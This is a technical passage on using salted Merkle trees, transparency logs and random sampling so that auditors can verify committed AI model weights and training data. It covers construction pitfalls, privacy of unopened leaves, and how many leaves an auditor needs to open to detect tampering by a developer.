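That leaves 26 steps, and the computation needed for an attack rises steeply as steps are added. By the second paper's estimates, a collision takes about 2^58 operations at 36 steps and 2^104 at 38. At 39 steps the method no longer yields an effective attack on SHA-256. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the record for preimage attacks from 45 steps to 47, also only in theory, and none of these attacks threatens the full function.

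In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so the implications for SHA-256 are hard to assess. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Mozilla understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system, which SHA-256 is not, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The two companies also say that the findings don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, one of which, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, can run on SHA-256.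 This is encouraging but indirect evidence about SHA-256, since SLH-DSA doesn't depend on collision resistance.

Some evidence comes from ciphers, which are more closely related to hash functions. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a standard cipher, but found no stronger attack. This evidence dates from July, before the December announcement, and is about AES rather than SHA-256.

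So SHA-256 remains a sound choice for the tree, but this conclusion doesn't extend to the developer's signature on the root if that signature uses an elliptic curve, as many do.

A later collision attack also wouldn't undo an earlier commitment, since opening the March root differently in December would take a second preimage. The risk is that the developer already had a collision attack in March and used it to prepare two models. This is harder to dismiss than usual because the companies most likely to face such audits are now finding new attacks with their own models, and The Hacker News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods. A precaution that takes little extra work is to publish two roots over the same components, one with SHA-256 and one with SHA3-256, which has a very different design. A cheating developer would then need two models that collide under both.

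### Construction errors

The collision argument assumes that the auditor knows which hashes are leaves, how many leaves there are, and which position is being opened. Trees that leave any of these unspecified can fail even with a perfect hash function.

The best-known mistake is to hash leaves and internal nodes in the same way. The input to an internal node is then just two 32-byte hashes, and a component can also be 64 bytes long. A dishonest developer could join the hashes of two records, x and y, and list the resulting 64 bytes as a single component, such as a short run of 4-bit weights, where any bytes look plausible. Later the developer can open that component as weights, or go one level deeper and open x. The same root then covers two different sets of components, without the developer having to find a hash collision.

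The prefixes prevent this because every leaf input begins with 0x00 and every node input with 0x01, so no input can serve as both. Laurie and colleagues state that second-preimage resistance requires this separation. The prefix adds one byte to each hash input. In the code of Sigsum, a project for public logs, the leaf and node functions each write their own prefix first.

Bitcoin had a different problem. Its trees pair up the hashes on each level, and when the number is odd, the last hash is paired with a copy of itself. A list of six transactions therefore has the same root as a list of eight in which the last two appear twice:

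```
1 2 3 4 5 6        →  (12) (34) (56)        →  (12)(34)  (56)(56)
1 2 3 4 5 6 5 6    →  (12) (34) (56) (56)   →  (12)(34)  (56)(56)
```

In 2012 Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that followed from this. An attacker could take a valid block, repeat some of its transactions and send it to another computer on the network. That computer would reject the block, record its hash as invalid, and then refuse the genuine block, which has the same hash. In an audit, the same construction would let a developer claim that one root commits to either of two datasets, one with certain records repeated. The RFC 9162 rules avoid the problem because they move an unpaired hash up the tree without copying it.

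Some libraries sort the two hashes at each node before joining them, so that a proof doesn't have to record which hash goes on the left and which on the right. The auditor then learns that a component is in the tree but not where. If the leaves don't include names either, a developer who is asked for the key matrix of layer 40 could hand over the one from layer 39, which has the same shape.

The auditor needs to know the size of the tree as well as the component's position, because the same proof can pass for different positions in trees of different sizes. In a tree with seven leaves, the proof for the last component, at position 6, has two hashes, both on the left. The verification code also accepts that component and those hashes as position 5 in a tree with six leaves, because the calculation is identical. The developer should therefore publish the number of leaves, n, with the root,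 ideally by hashing the two together as H(0x02 ‖ n ‖ root), and include each component's name or position in its leaf.

Training audits also depend on positions. Su and colleagues check the saved model states at the start and end of a training interval against positions i and i + 1 of the committed sequence. This prevents a provider from combining a starting state from one part of the run with an end state from another.

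### Opening several leaves at once

Proofs for neighbouring leaves overlap, so sending them separately wastes space. In the toy tree, separate proofs for tensors 4 and 5 contain six hashes. A combined proof needs only two, 125 and 788, because the auditor can compute the rest from the tensors.

To make a combined proof, the developer marks the requested leaves and works upward. At each level, the developer adds every unmarked sibling of a marked hash to the proof, then marks the parents of the marked hashes. If the developer sorts the tensors alphabetically by their Hugging Face names, the nine tensors of layer 40 occupy positions 317 to 325. Separate proofs for these tensors contain 90 hashes in total (2,880 bytes), while a combined proof contains 12 (384 bytes).

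Combining proofs saves much more when the leaves are small. At 4 KiB per leaf, layer 40 has about 418,000 leaves, and their separate proofs would total almost 350 MB. A combined proof for an unbroken run of leaves needs at most two hashes per level, which is less than 1.7 KB here. Scattered leaves have fewer hashes in common, so a hundred 1 MiB chunks chosen at random still need about 950 hashes instead of 1,800. That saving hardly matters next to 100 MiB of weights.

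Combined proofs are also easier to get wrong. The auditor's program should work out which hashes it needs, and in what order, from the positions and the tree size. It should use each hash exactly once and reject the proof if any are missing or left over. In 2023 OpenZeppelin, which maintains widely used code for blockchain contracts, fixed a flaw in its check of combined proofs. The flaw let anyone who built a tree with a suitable node in it forge a combined proof for any set of leaves. In an audit, the developer being checked builds the tree, so it could exploit a flaw like this.

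### Proving that something is absent

One inclusion proof can't show that a component is missing, but if the tree's leaves are sorted alphabetically by name, a pair of proofs can. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether layer 40 has a tensor called `model.layers.40.self_attn.q_norm.weight`, which some other models have. It would come between the layer's `self_attn.o_proj.weight` and `self_attn.q_proj.weight`. The developer gives inclusion proofs for those two, at positions 323 and 324. Because the positions are adjacent, the tree has no `q_norm` tensor for that layer.

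The auditor needs the two names to check this, but not the weights. If each leaf is made by hashing a tensor's name together with a hash of its weights, the developer can reveal the name and the hash of the weights while keeping the weights private. For training records, a hash of the record can replace the name, but it needs a salt or some other protection against guessing.

The proof assumes a sorted tree, but the root doesn't show whether the tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could place the extra tensor at the end, out of order, and still open positions 323 and 324 to "prove" its absence. To rule this out, someone would have to check the order of the whole list, which is easy with 723 names and difficult with a billion private records.

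A sparse Merkle tree lets the developer prove that a record is absent, because it gives every possible key its own position. The developer hashes the key to 256 bits, and each bit decides whether to go left or right at one level of a tree 256 levels deep. Nearly all positions are empty, and every empty position holds the same fixed value. To show that a record is absent, the developer proves that its position holds this value. The developer can't hide the record elsewhere, because the auditor would only accept it there. Most of the 256 sibling hashes in a proof are hashes of empty subtrees, which the auditor can compute, so the developer leaves them out. For a billion records, the developer sends about 30 hashes and a note of where they go, roughly 1 KB in total.

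Both methods search for an exact key. Adding one space to a training document changes its hash, so proving that one version is absent doesn't rule out the other.

### Connecting an old root to a new one

For a collection that only grows, such as a dataset the developer adds to each month, a consistency proof shows that the newer tree contains everything in the older one, unchanged and in the same order.

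Suppose the toy tree had only its first six tensors when the developer published it. The old root was the hash of 788 and 526, which is 815. The developer later adds tensors 6 and 7, publishes 711, and sends the auditor three hashes: 526, 125 and 788. The auditor computes both roots from them:

```
old root:   node(788, 526)              =  815
new root:   node(788, node(526, 125))   =  711
```

The hashes 788 and 526 cover all six original tensors and appear in both calculations. The auditor sees none of the tensors, but if the developer had altered one of those six, at least one root would come out wrong.

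Laurie and colleagues give the maximum proof length as log2(n), rounded up, plus one hash. For a dataset that has grown from 1 billion records to 1.2 billion, that is 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. The tree sizes again have to come from the published commitments. According to the docs.rs page for one Merkle-tree library, a successful check doesn't confirm the size of either tree, because several combinations of sizes can fit the same proof.

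A growing tree is hard to keep sorted, because a new record usually belongs somewhere in the middle and shifts every record after it. A developer who wants both kinds of proof can keep two trees over the same records, but then has to show that their contents match.

The developer can keep an append-only tree whose leaves are the Merkle roots of successive models. When the developer releases a new model in June, its root becomes a new leaf, and a consistency proof shows that the March root is still in the tree. Consistency proofs don't suit a tree of one model's weights, since retraining changes almost every tensor.

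## Keeping the undisclosed parts secret

Every inclusion proof contains hashes of data that the developer did not open. For trained weights this is usually harmless, because nobody can guess the 67 million numbers in a large attention matrix. But the hash function and the serialization rule are public, so anyone who can guess a component can hash the guess and compare. Several parts of an AI system are easy to guess:

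- Normalization tensors, the short lists of scaling factors, normally start training with every value at 1. The example model has 161 of them. If a leaf matches a list of ones, training never changed that tensor.
- A newspaper can hash its own articles in the committed format and look for them among the leaves of a dataset.
- If a customer record follows a known template and only a ten-digit phone number is missing, there are ten billion versions to try. One graphics card can do that in seconds.
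- A developer who starts from a public model may leave whole layers unchanged, and anyone can download the originals.

### How a proof can give away the base model

Suppose the developer made the March model by fine-tuning a public model, which means training it further on new data. The developer retrained layers 40 to 79 but did not change layers 0 to 39 or the two tables that convert between text and numbers. The leaves have no salts. An auditor asks for layer 40 and receives its nine tensors with the combined proof of 12 hashes.

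In alphabetical order, layer 40 starts at position 317, and every tensor before it happens to be frozen. Six of the 12 hashes cover those 317 tensors:

```
positions   0–255   both tables, layers 0–3 and 10–33, start of layer 34
          256–287   rest of layer 34, layers 35 and 36, most of layer 37
          288–303   rest of layer 37, layer 38, start of layer 39
          304–311   rest of layer 39, start of layer 4
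          312–315   four more tensors of layer 4
          316       last tensor of layer 4
```

The auditor downloads a public model with the same dimensions, hashes its tensors by the same rule and computes the same six values. If they match, the auditor has identified the base model and knows that at least 317 of the 723 tensors are exact copies. Hashing one candidate takes a few minutes, and few public models have these dimensions. The proof is 384 bytes long, and anyone who has it can run the same test without seeing any of the developer's weights.

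An auditor may want to know which base model the developer used, because its licence may restrict how others use it, it may have a known backdoor, or the developer may have claimed to have trained the model from scratch. But leaving out salts is a poor way to provide this information, because a developer who wants to hide the base can change one weight in each tensor by the smallest possible step, and then none of the hashes will match.

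### Adding a salt to each leaf

The remedy is to hash each component together with its own secret salt. The developer can derive all the salts from one key:

1. Generate a random 32-byte key K and keep it secret.
2. Compute a salt for each leaf from K and the leaf's name, using HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. Without K, the results look random.
3. Hash each salt together with its component, then build the tree and publish the root as before.
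4. To open a leaf, send the component, its salt and the inclusion proof, but never K.

```
salt = HMAC( K, kind ‖ name ‖ chunk number ‖ revision )
leaf = SHA256( 0x00 ‖ salt ‖ component )
```

The revision number goes up whenever the component changes. All salts should have the same length, so that the developer can't later move the boundary between salt and component.

The auditor's only extra step is to put the salt in front of the component before hashing it. Anyone testing a guess about an unopened leaf must now also guess the 32 random bytes of its salt, which is infeasible. The inner nodes don't need salts because they depend on salted leaves. In the example, the six hashes would no longer match those of the public model. Salts don't weaken binding, since opening a leaf in two ways would still require a hash collision.

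The developer can still prove where the frozen layers came from by revealing the salts of the 362 frozen tensors, less than 12 KB in total, with an inclusion proof. The auditor then takes the weights from the public model and recomputes the leaves.

### The SD-JWT standard

The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a standard for the same problem in digital identity documents. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes the format, SD-JWT. An issuer, such as a government office, signs a list of hashes, one for each fact about a person. Each hash covers a random salt, the name of the fact and its value. To prove their address but not their birth date, the person sends the signed list and the salt, name and value for the address only. The recipient hashes these and looks for the result in the list.

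Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits per salt and require the issuer to choose each salt independently of the others. Deriving the salts from one key, K, does not strictly meet the independence requirement, but it does achieve its purpose, which is to keep revealed salts from helping anyone find the rest. It also saves storage, because independent 32-byte salts for a billion records would take up 32 GB, while K takes up 32 bytes. However, a thief who steals K can derive every salt.

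SD-JWT encodes everything as text, which would add about a third to the size of a tensor. *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of a version for a binary format, which would suit weights better.

An issuer can also add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers, so that the recipient can't count the real entries. Fett and colleagues recommend them when an entry's existence is itself revealing, as with a membership number that only members have. A developer could use decoys to pad the list of safety filters to 16 leaves, whether it has three filters or twelve. Padding the weights from 723 leaves to 1,024 wouldn't lengthen the longest proof, which already has ten hashes. The agreed "none" value for an empty kind of component also needs a salt, or anyone who sees its hash will recognise it.

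Decoys are riskier in an audit than in an identity document. The recipient of an SD-JWT trusts the issuer, but in an audit the developer is both the issuer and the party being audited. The developer could claim that a real filter is a decoy and refuse to open it. A decoy should therefore be an ordinary salted leaf containing the word "decoy", which the developer can open if the auditor asks.

### Reused, stolen and lost salts

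If all leaves share one salt, the first opening reveals it and the whole tree is open to guessing again. A less obvious mistake is to reuse a component's salt after changing the component. Suppose the developer opens the system prompt in March and edits it in April without changing the salt. An auditor who sees the new leaf hash can try likely edits of the March prompt until one matches.

Raising the revision number prevents this, because the edited prompt gets a new salt. Unchanged components keep their salts and therefore their hashes, so the auditor can still compare the subtree roots from before and after a release. A developer who doesn't want to show which components changed can raise every revision number, but then needs another way to prove that any component stayed the same.

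If someone steals the key K, they can test guesses against every hash the developer has handed out. The developer can't fix this by choosing a new key, because other people already have the old root and proofs. Trained weights remain safe because guessing them is still impractical.

Losing K is worse for the audit because the developer can no longer open any leaf whose salt it hasn't saved elsewhere, even though the root still binds it. The auditor can't tell a lost key from a refusal, so it has to treat both as a failed check. The developer can guard against this by keeping a copy of K with a third party. This is much less sensitive than handing over the model, since K alone doesn't reveal any weights.

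### What salts do not hide

Even with a fresh salt for every leaf, an auditor can still learn a good deal:

- **The number of leaves.** The developer publishes it with the root. A count of 723 is nine times 80 plus three, which suggests an 80-layer model of a common design. With 10 MB chunks, a count of about 14,000 gives away the model's total size.
- **Names and shapes, if the developer shows them.** An 8,192 by 1,024 key matrix beside an 8,192 by 8,192 query matrix shows that groups of eight attention heads share their keys. The salted leaf hides its own name, but the inventory and proofs of absence can reveal it.
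- **Which leaves changed between versions**, if unchanged components keep their salts.
- **That two audits concern the same model.** Two auditors who compare roots can see this even if the developer opened nothing for either of them. This is usually welcome, but a developer who sells one model under two names would need two trees with different keys to hide it.
- **Some absent records, in a sparse tree.** A record's position there comes from a hash of its content, which the salt in the leaf doesn't affect. If a proof shows that a neighbouring subtree is empty, the auditor can rule out every document that would belong in it.

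Opening a leaf reveals all of its contents and anything that can be inferred from them. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an auditor who receives the retrained layer 40 can probably identify the base model by comparing the weights, with or without salts. The salts still hide which of the other layers are exact copies of the base model's.

The auditor can also pass an opened leaf on to others, who can use its salt and inclusion proof to verify that it is genuine. Fett and colleagues point out that leaks do more harm when outsiders can verify the data, and advise recipients to delete what they no longer need. If a component is easy to guess, the auditor has to delete its salt too, because anyone with the salt and the leaf hash can recover the content by guessing.

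### Opening a component or proving something about it

Suppose the auditor only needs to know that a safety filter blocks every output with a risk score above 0.8. The developer could disclose the filter's settings, but anyone who learned the exact threshold could write requests that produce harmful outputs scoring just below it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that the committed threshold is at most 0.8 without revealing its exact value.

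Such a proof has a public part and a private part. In Luck and colleagues' version for auditing models, the public part is the commitments and the test data, and the private part is the model, the training data and the random values behind the commitments. For the filter, the public part is the root and the claim "at most 0.8", and the private part is the settings, their salt and the path to the root. The auditor learns only that the developer knows settings that fit both the root and the claim.

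The computation needed for the proof depends heavily on the size of the component, because the proof has to cover the hashing as well. A standard design for SHA-256 uses about 27,000 constraints, or elementary equations, for every 64-byte block. A short settings leaf and its path to the root might come to 14 blocks, or fewer than 400,000 constraints, which a laptop can handle. A 134 MB attention matrix has about 2.1 million blocks and would need 57 billion constraints for the hashing alone. Some newer hash functions need far fewer constraints, but cryptographers have studied them much less than SHA-256, and the developer would have to choose one before building the tree.

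Opening also lets the auditor notice things nobody thought to ask about. A zero-knowledge proof establishes one claim, fixed in advance, and it can be valid even if that claim was badly chosen. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing private models and found six at least partly vulnerable to a developer who knows the test data beforehand and prepares the training data to suit it.

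### Commitments based on polynomials

Another family of commitments uses polynomials instead of hashes. For example, the polynomial f(X) = X² + 1 represents the numbers 1, 2 and 5 because those are its values at X = 0, 1 and 2. The commitment is the value of f at a secret point τ, hidden in a point on an elliptic curve.

To open position 2 as 5, the developer divides f(X) − 5 by X − 2 and gets X + 2 with no remainder. The proof is the value of X + 2 at τ, concealed in the same way. The verifier uses the properties of the curve to check that f(τ) − 5 = (τ + 2)(τ − 2) without learning τ. If the developer claims 6 instead, the division leaves a remainder, so no quotient fits.

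*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials with several variables, one for each dimension of a tensor. This makes the polynomial much faster to find. For 4,096 numbers, using two variables instead of one cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125. Baser and colleagues arrange the commitments in a tree and compare it with a Merkle tree. Both trees have 64 children per node and were tested with up to 16.8 million leaves. The Merkle tree was the fastest to build and to produce proofs from. By the paper's ratios, the polynomial tree took a few times longer to build. But Baser and colleagues write that Merkle proofs are 63 times larger and come "without privacy guarantees".

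The factor of 63 comes from using 64 children per node, which means a Merkle proof needs 63 sibling hashes at each level. Over four levels, that makes 252 hashes, or about 8 KB. A binary Merkle tree with the same number of leaves needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The path through the polynomial tree also takes 768 bytes in the paper's accounting for one run of a model. Although the two figures are for different trees, the polynomial tree's size advantage seems to mostly disappear when the Merkle tree is binary.

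The paper also reports that checking a Merkle proof takes about 17 seconds, while checking its own proof takes 12 milliseconds. Hashing 8 KB takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so the 17 seconds must include other work. That figure is closer to the time needed to rehash all 16.8 million leaves.

The privacy claim is correct for the Merkle tree in the comparison, which hashes the bare values, but not for one with salted leaves. The polynomial commitments are themselves open to guessing, because the same tensor always gives the same commitment. Baser and colleagues use this to check that two companies handled the same data. Someone with a copy of a public model's layer could also use it to recognise that layer left frozen in another model. Baser and colleagues prove that their commitments are binding, but they don't prove that they are hiding. Adding a random component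 to the polynomial would prevent this guessing, much as a salt does for a hash.

Baser and colleagues' scheme commits to the intermediate values of a run, and the verifier checks samples of them using its own copy of the weights. The scheme was not designed to keep weights from an auditor.

With polynomial commitments, unlike hashes, multiplying the commitments to two tensors gives the commitment to their sum. A developer could use this to show that a new tensor equals an old one plus a committed update without opening any of the three commitments.

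However, the scheme's binding could fail in two ways. First, someone has to generate τ, publish 80.6 MB of values derived from it and then destroy it, and anyone who keeps τ can open a commitment to any value. Second, a large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic curve the scheme depends on and work out τ from the published values, so the scheme is a poor basis for a commitment that has to last for decades. A salted Merkle tree is the better choice for opening whole tensors.

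### Four typical requests

The table applies these choices to the example model. Every opening also needs an inclusion proof.

| The auditor wants to know | Open | Prove in zero knowledge | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether layer 40 belongs to the March model | The layer's nine tensors and their salts | Nothing | The other 714 tensors and K |
| Which layers come unchanged from a public model | The salts of the frozen tensors | Nothing | The retrained layers and K |
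| Whether a certain document is in the training data | The record and its salt, if it is there | That no record matches it, if a proof of absence would reveal too much about other records | All other records and K |
| Whether a filter's threshold is at most 0.8 | Nothing | That the committed threshold is at most 0.8 | The exact threshold, its salt and K |

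## Publishing the root and choosing what the auditor opens

An inclusion proof is only as good as the root it leads to. If the developer hands over the root on the day of the audit, every proof can be correct and the auditor still learns nothing about March, because the developer could have built the tree that morning to suit the questions it expected. The order of events therefore matters as much as the hashing:

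| Step | What happens | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build | The developer freezes the components and builds the tree before knowing what the auditor will ask | The developer tidies up whatever the auditor is about to examine |
| 2. Sign | The developer signs a statement that contains the root | The developer later denies that the root was its own |
| 3. Timestamp | An outside party confirms when it received the statement | The developer passes off a new root as one from March |
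| 4. Log | A public or regulator-held log keeps the statement permanently | The developer shows the auditor one root and the regulator another |
| 5. Choose | The auditor picks leaves once the log entry exists | The developer prepares only the leaves it will have to open |
| 6. Open | The developer sends those leaves, with salts and proofs, by a deadline | The developer skips the leaves that would fail |
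| 7. Check | The auditor recomputes the root and examines the contents | A substituted leaf, or a genuine one with a problem in it, goes unnoticed |
| 8. Record | The auditor signs a list of the positions, how it chose them and every result, including refusals | Either side misreports what the audit covered |

### Signing and dating the root

The developer should sign more than the 32 bytes of the root, because the root alone doesn't identify the model or the rules for hashing it. A statement for the running example might look like this:

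```
developer:   Example AI
model:       example-70b, March 2026
root:        9f3c…e1
leaves:      number of leaves in each of the seven subtrees
rules:       SHA-256, serialization rules version 2
replaces:    hash of the previous statement for this model
```

If the statement left out the rules, a developer whose tensor failed to match could blame a difference in serialization. The last line links the statements into a chain, so the auditor can tell which root is current. The chain also makes it harder for a developer to register roots for many candidate models and later pick whichever suits the audit. Given the doubts about elliptic curves since December 2026, the signature should use a post-quantum scheme such as SLH-DSA, alone or alongside an older one.

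A timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain date. It doesn't show when the developer built the tree, but the auditor needs a latest date because the main danger in an audit is a tree built too late. The auditor could note when the statement arrived, but that would satisfy only the auditor, which is one reason to use a log.

### Transparency logs and SCITT

A transparency log is a list that anyone with access can read and that its operator can extend but not secretly rewrite. Software developers already use such logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Sigstore, for example, ties short-lived signing keys to people's existing identities and records the signatures in a transparency log.

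In June 2026 the IETF published a general design called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. In the version that Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out, registration works as follows:

1. An issuer, here the developer, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log.
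2. The service checks the signature and applies its admission rules, which are themselves entries in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and records the time.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement.

The log can itself be a Merkle tree, with signed statements as its leaves and an inclusion proof in each receipt. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check a receipt offline. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt format, which covers inclusion and consistency proofs.

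Both documents are Proposed Standards, the first formal level of internet standard. Two companion documents were still awaiting publication in summer 2026, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. One describes how programs communicate with a transparency service, and the other adds a further receipt format. The example statements and receipts in the main document use 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, but the format allows other algorithms. Until services switch algorithms, an auditor should check both the receipt and the entry in the log itself, since someone who could forge the service's signature could forge a receipt.

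### Showing different roots to different people

Suppose the developer gives root A to the auditor and root B to the regulator. If only A is in the log, the developer has no receipt for B. If both are in the log, anyone who lists the developer's entries will find two statements for one model. A receipt for A is valid whether or not B exists, so the auditor has to search the log for everything the developer has registered.

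The log's operator could help the developer by showing the auditor and the regulator different versions of the log, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. Catching it depends on the auditor and the regulator comparing the log roots they have seen. If one saw the log at 5,000 entries and the other at 5,200, they ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce if the two versions have diverged. The operator signed the conflicting receipts, so they are also evidence against it. A developer can make such collusion harder by registering the same statement with several services, which SCITT allows.

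Birkholz and colleagues point out that issuers, in this case the developer, can register false statements in a log, or register some and hold back others. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) describes SCITT as deliberately "content-agnostic", leaving the meaning of statements to the people who rely on them. The service has no duty to interpret what it records, so it could accept 32 random bytes as the root of a model.

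A public log has the most readers, which gives it the best chance of exposing a second root. But it also shows competitors the developer's release dates and the leaf counts, from which they can infer the models' sizes. To limit this, the developer can register a salted hash of the statement and show the statement itself only to the auditor and regulator. The entry's header still names the developer and the model, so readers can spot duplicates.

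A log held by the regulator keeps its entries private, but outsiders have to trust the regulator not to alter them. If the regulator publishes the log's own root every day, the entries stay private and the regulator can't rewrite them unnoticed.

### Why the choice of leaves comes after the commitment

If the developer learns before building the tree that the auditor will open positions 12, 317 and 640, it can put genuine tensors in those three places and anything in the other 720. Every opening the auditor requests will still match the root.

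*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in a network of strangers' computers that run language models for payment. Some of the computers act as verifiers and repeat the work of others. Since most answers are computed honestly, a verifier can save money by approving them without doing the work. To prevent this, each verifier has to post a Merkle root over the intermediate values it computed. Once the roots are final, a program on a blockchain draws random positions using a verifiable random function, whose output nobody can predict without a secret key but anyone can check afterwards. The verifier then opens the leaves at those positions with inclusion proofs, and loses its deposit if any value differs from the original by more than a set tolerance.

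Wang (2026) assumes the same rule in a proof about *NanoZK*, a system in which a provider proves in zero knowledge that it computed each layer of a model correctly. The provider publishes a commitment to the values passing between layers, and the auditor may save time by checking the proofs for only some layers. Wang shows that each checked layer keeps its full guarantee, while tampering confined to unchecked layers goes undetected. The auditor must choose the layers only after the provider has committed to all the values, because a provider that knew the choice earlier could cheat in the layers that nobody will check.

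Wang suggests computing the choice from a hash of the published commitments, so that neither side controls it. This is convenient but risky when the sample is small, because the developer can retry. Suppose a tenth of the leaves are faulty and the hash selects 29. The sample will miss every faulty leaf about one time in 21. The developer can change one salt, recompute the ten or twenty hashes above it, and see which leaves the new root selects. By repeating this, it can find a root whose sample misses every faulty leaf in a fraction of a second. Making this search infeasible would require a sample of about 840 leaves, which would reduce the chance of missing every faulty leaf to below 1 in 2^128.

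A random value that doesn't exist until after the developer has registered the root solves the problem more cheaply. It could come from a public lottery, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, or dice that the two sides roll together. With n leaves, the auditor computes

```
seed       = SHA256( root ‖ random value )
position_j = SHA256( seed ‖ j ) mod n        for j = 1, 2, 3, …
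```

and skips any repeats. The two sides should name the source and the time of the draw beforehand, or one of them could wait for a convenient value. Anyone can later repeat the calculation to confirm that the auditor didn't go easy on the developer.

Some leaves matter more than others, which is a reason not to choose them all at random. Wang ranks layers by how strongly small changes in their weights affect the output. In three small models, checking the top half of the layers covered between 62% and 86% of the total sensitivity, on average 9.6 percentage points more than checking a random half. However, the developer can compute the same ranking and tamper with lower-ranked layers. Wang therefore presents the method as a way to save effort, and assumes that the provider either doesn't know how the auditor chooses or might escape detection. An auditor can choose a few leaves for specific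 reasons, such as those of layer 40, and draw the rest at random.

### How many leaves to open

A leaf is faulty if it would fail the auditor's check. Depending on the audit, it might be a dataset record containing personal data, or a chunk of a 4-bit model that doesn't match the result of quantizing the BF16 original. It might also be a tensor that has changed since March, if the auditor reads the tensors from the files in use rather than from a saved copy of the March model.

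Suppose a of the n leaves are faulty and the auditor opens k different ones at random. The first opening misses the faulty leaves with probability (n − a)/n. If it does, the second misses them with probability (n − a − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives

```
P(miss) = (n−a)/n · (n−a−1)/(n−1) · … · (n−a−k+1)/(n−k+1)

        ≈ (1 − a/n)^k        when k is small compared with n
```

If 10% of the leaves are faulty, 29 openings miss all of them with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of openings needed for 95% detection is about 3 divided by the faulty share, or 30 openings for 10% and 300 for 1%. The size of the tree hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so the same 29 openings work for 14,000 chunks and for a billion records.

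When only one leaf is faulty, the product reduces to (n − k)/n, so the chance of detection is k/n. If one tensor among 723 is altered, an auditor who opens 29 has a 4% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires opening 687, which gives the auditor nearly the whole model.

For the example model in 14,000 chunks of 10 MB, 95% detection requires:

| Faulty chunks | Share of all chunks | Chunks to open | Data the auditor receives |
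|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 10% | 29 | 290 MB |
| 140 | 1% | About 295 | 3 GB |
| 14, the size of one large attention matrix | 0.1% | About 2,700 | 27 GB |
| 1 | 0.007% | 13,300 | 133 GB |

Smaller leaves help when a change fills a whole tensor, but not when a developer changes only a few numbers, since those fit in one chunk. If every chunk of one attention matrix has changed, the auditor has to open about 19% of the chunks to find the change, compared with 95% of the tensors if each leaf is a whole tensor.

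If all 29 openings pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the leaves are faulty. This is much weaker than saying the model is 95% likely to be unaltered.

Repeating an audit raises the chance of detection slowly if each run samples layers independently. Wang gives the chance of detection over r runs as at least 1 − (1 − s/L)^r, where s is the number of layers checked in each run and L is the total. Checking 8 of 80 layers gives 10% per run, so 29 runs give 95%. The formula suits a service that computes a new answer each time and might tamper with any layer. With a fixed tree, the auditor should avoid leaves it has already opened, so that ten runs of 8 layers cover all 80.

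### When to check every leaf

Sampling is enough when a fault matters only if it is widespread. If the developer has merged a LoRA adapter into the four attention matrices of every layer, 320 of the 723 tensors have changed, and six random openings will probably find one. Secretly quantizing the whole model changes nearly every large tensor. Sampling also works for claims about proportions, such as "fewer than 1% of the training records contain personal data", which the auditor can test with about 300 random records.

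Sampling leaves isn't enough when changing a single leaf can cause harm. Known editing techniques can replace a fact in a language model by changing one matrix, and one rewritten system prompt can change every answer. A sample also can't support a claim that something never occurs, such as "no record comes from this newspaper".

Penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection, as the deposits in Wang and colleagues' network do. But if the auditor catches an altered tensor only 4% of the time, the penalty has to be at least 25 times what the developer gains by cheating to make cheating unprofitable. For a model worth billions, such a penalty is hard to collect.

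The alternative is to check every leaf, so that no fault can fall outside a sample, without showing the auditor any weights. The auditor supplies a short program, and both sides read its source code. The developer runs it on its own hardware while the auditor watches. The program reads all 140 GB, applies the check to each leaf, recomputes the root and outputs only the root and a pass or fail. Hashing takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, so most of the effort is in the arrangements. The main weakness is that the machine might not have run that program on the right files, but an enclave can provide evidence that it did.

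None of this is necessary for small subtrees. The system prompt, configuration and filter thresholds together come to a few dozen leaves, so the auditor can ask to see them all, or have the program check them all if they are confidential.

### What current rules and pilots involve

The model documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests a hash but does not require one. Its "Model authenticity" entry is for evidence of where a model comes from and that it is genuine, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" or the web address of a hosted service. The entry applies only "where available", and the code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes.

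For audits of private models, this falls well short of a commitment. A company that serves its model online can give the web address, which stays the same when the weights change. Developers give the information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only on request, so they could compute the hash after the request arrives. The form doesn't specify what the hash should cover. Developers of openly released models, whose file hashes are easiest to check, are mostly exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. A similar rule for the weights and the salt key would keep old roots usable.

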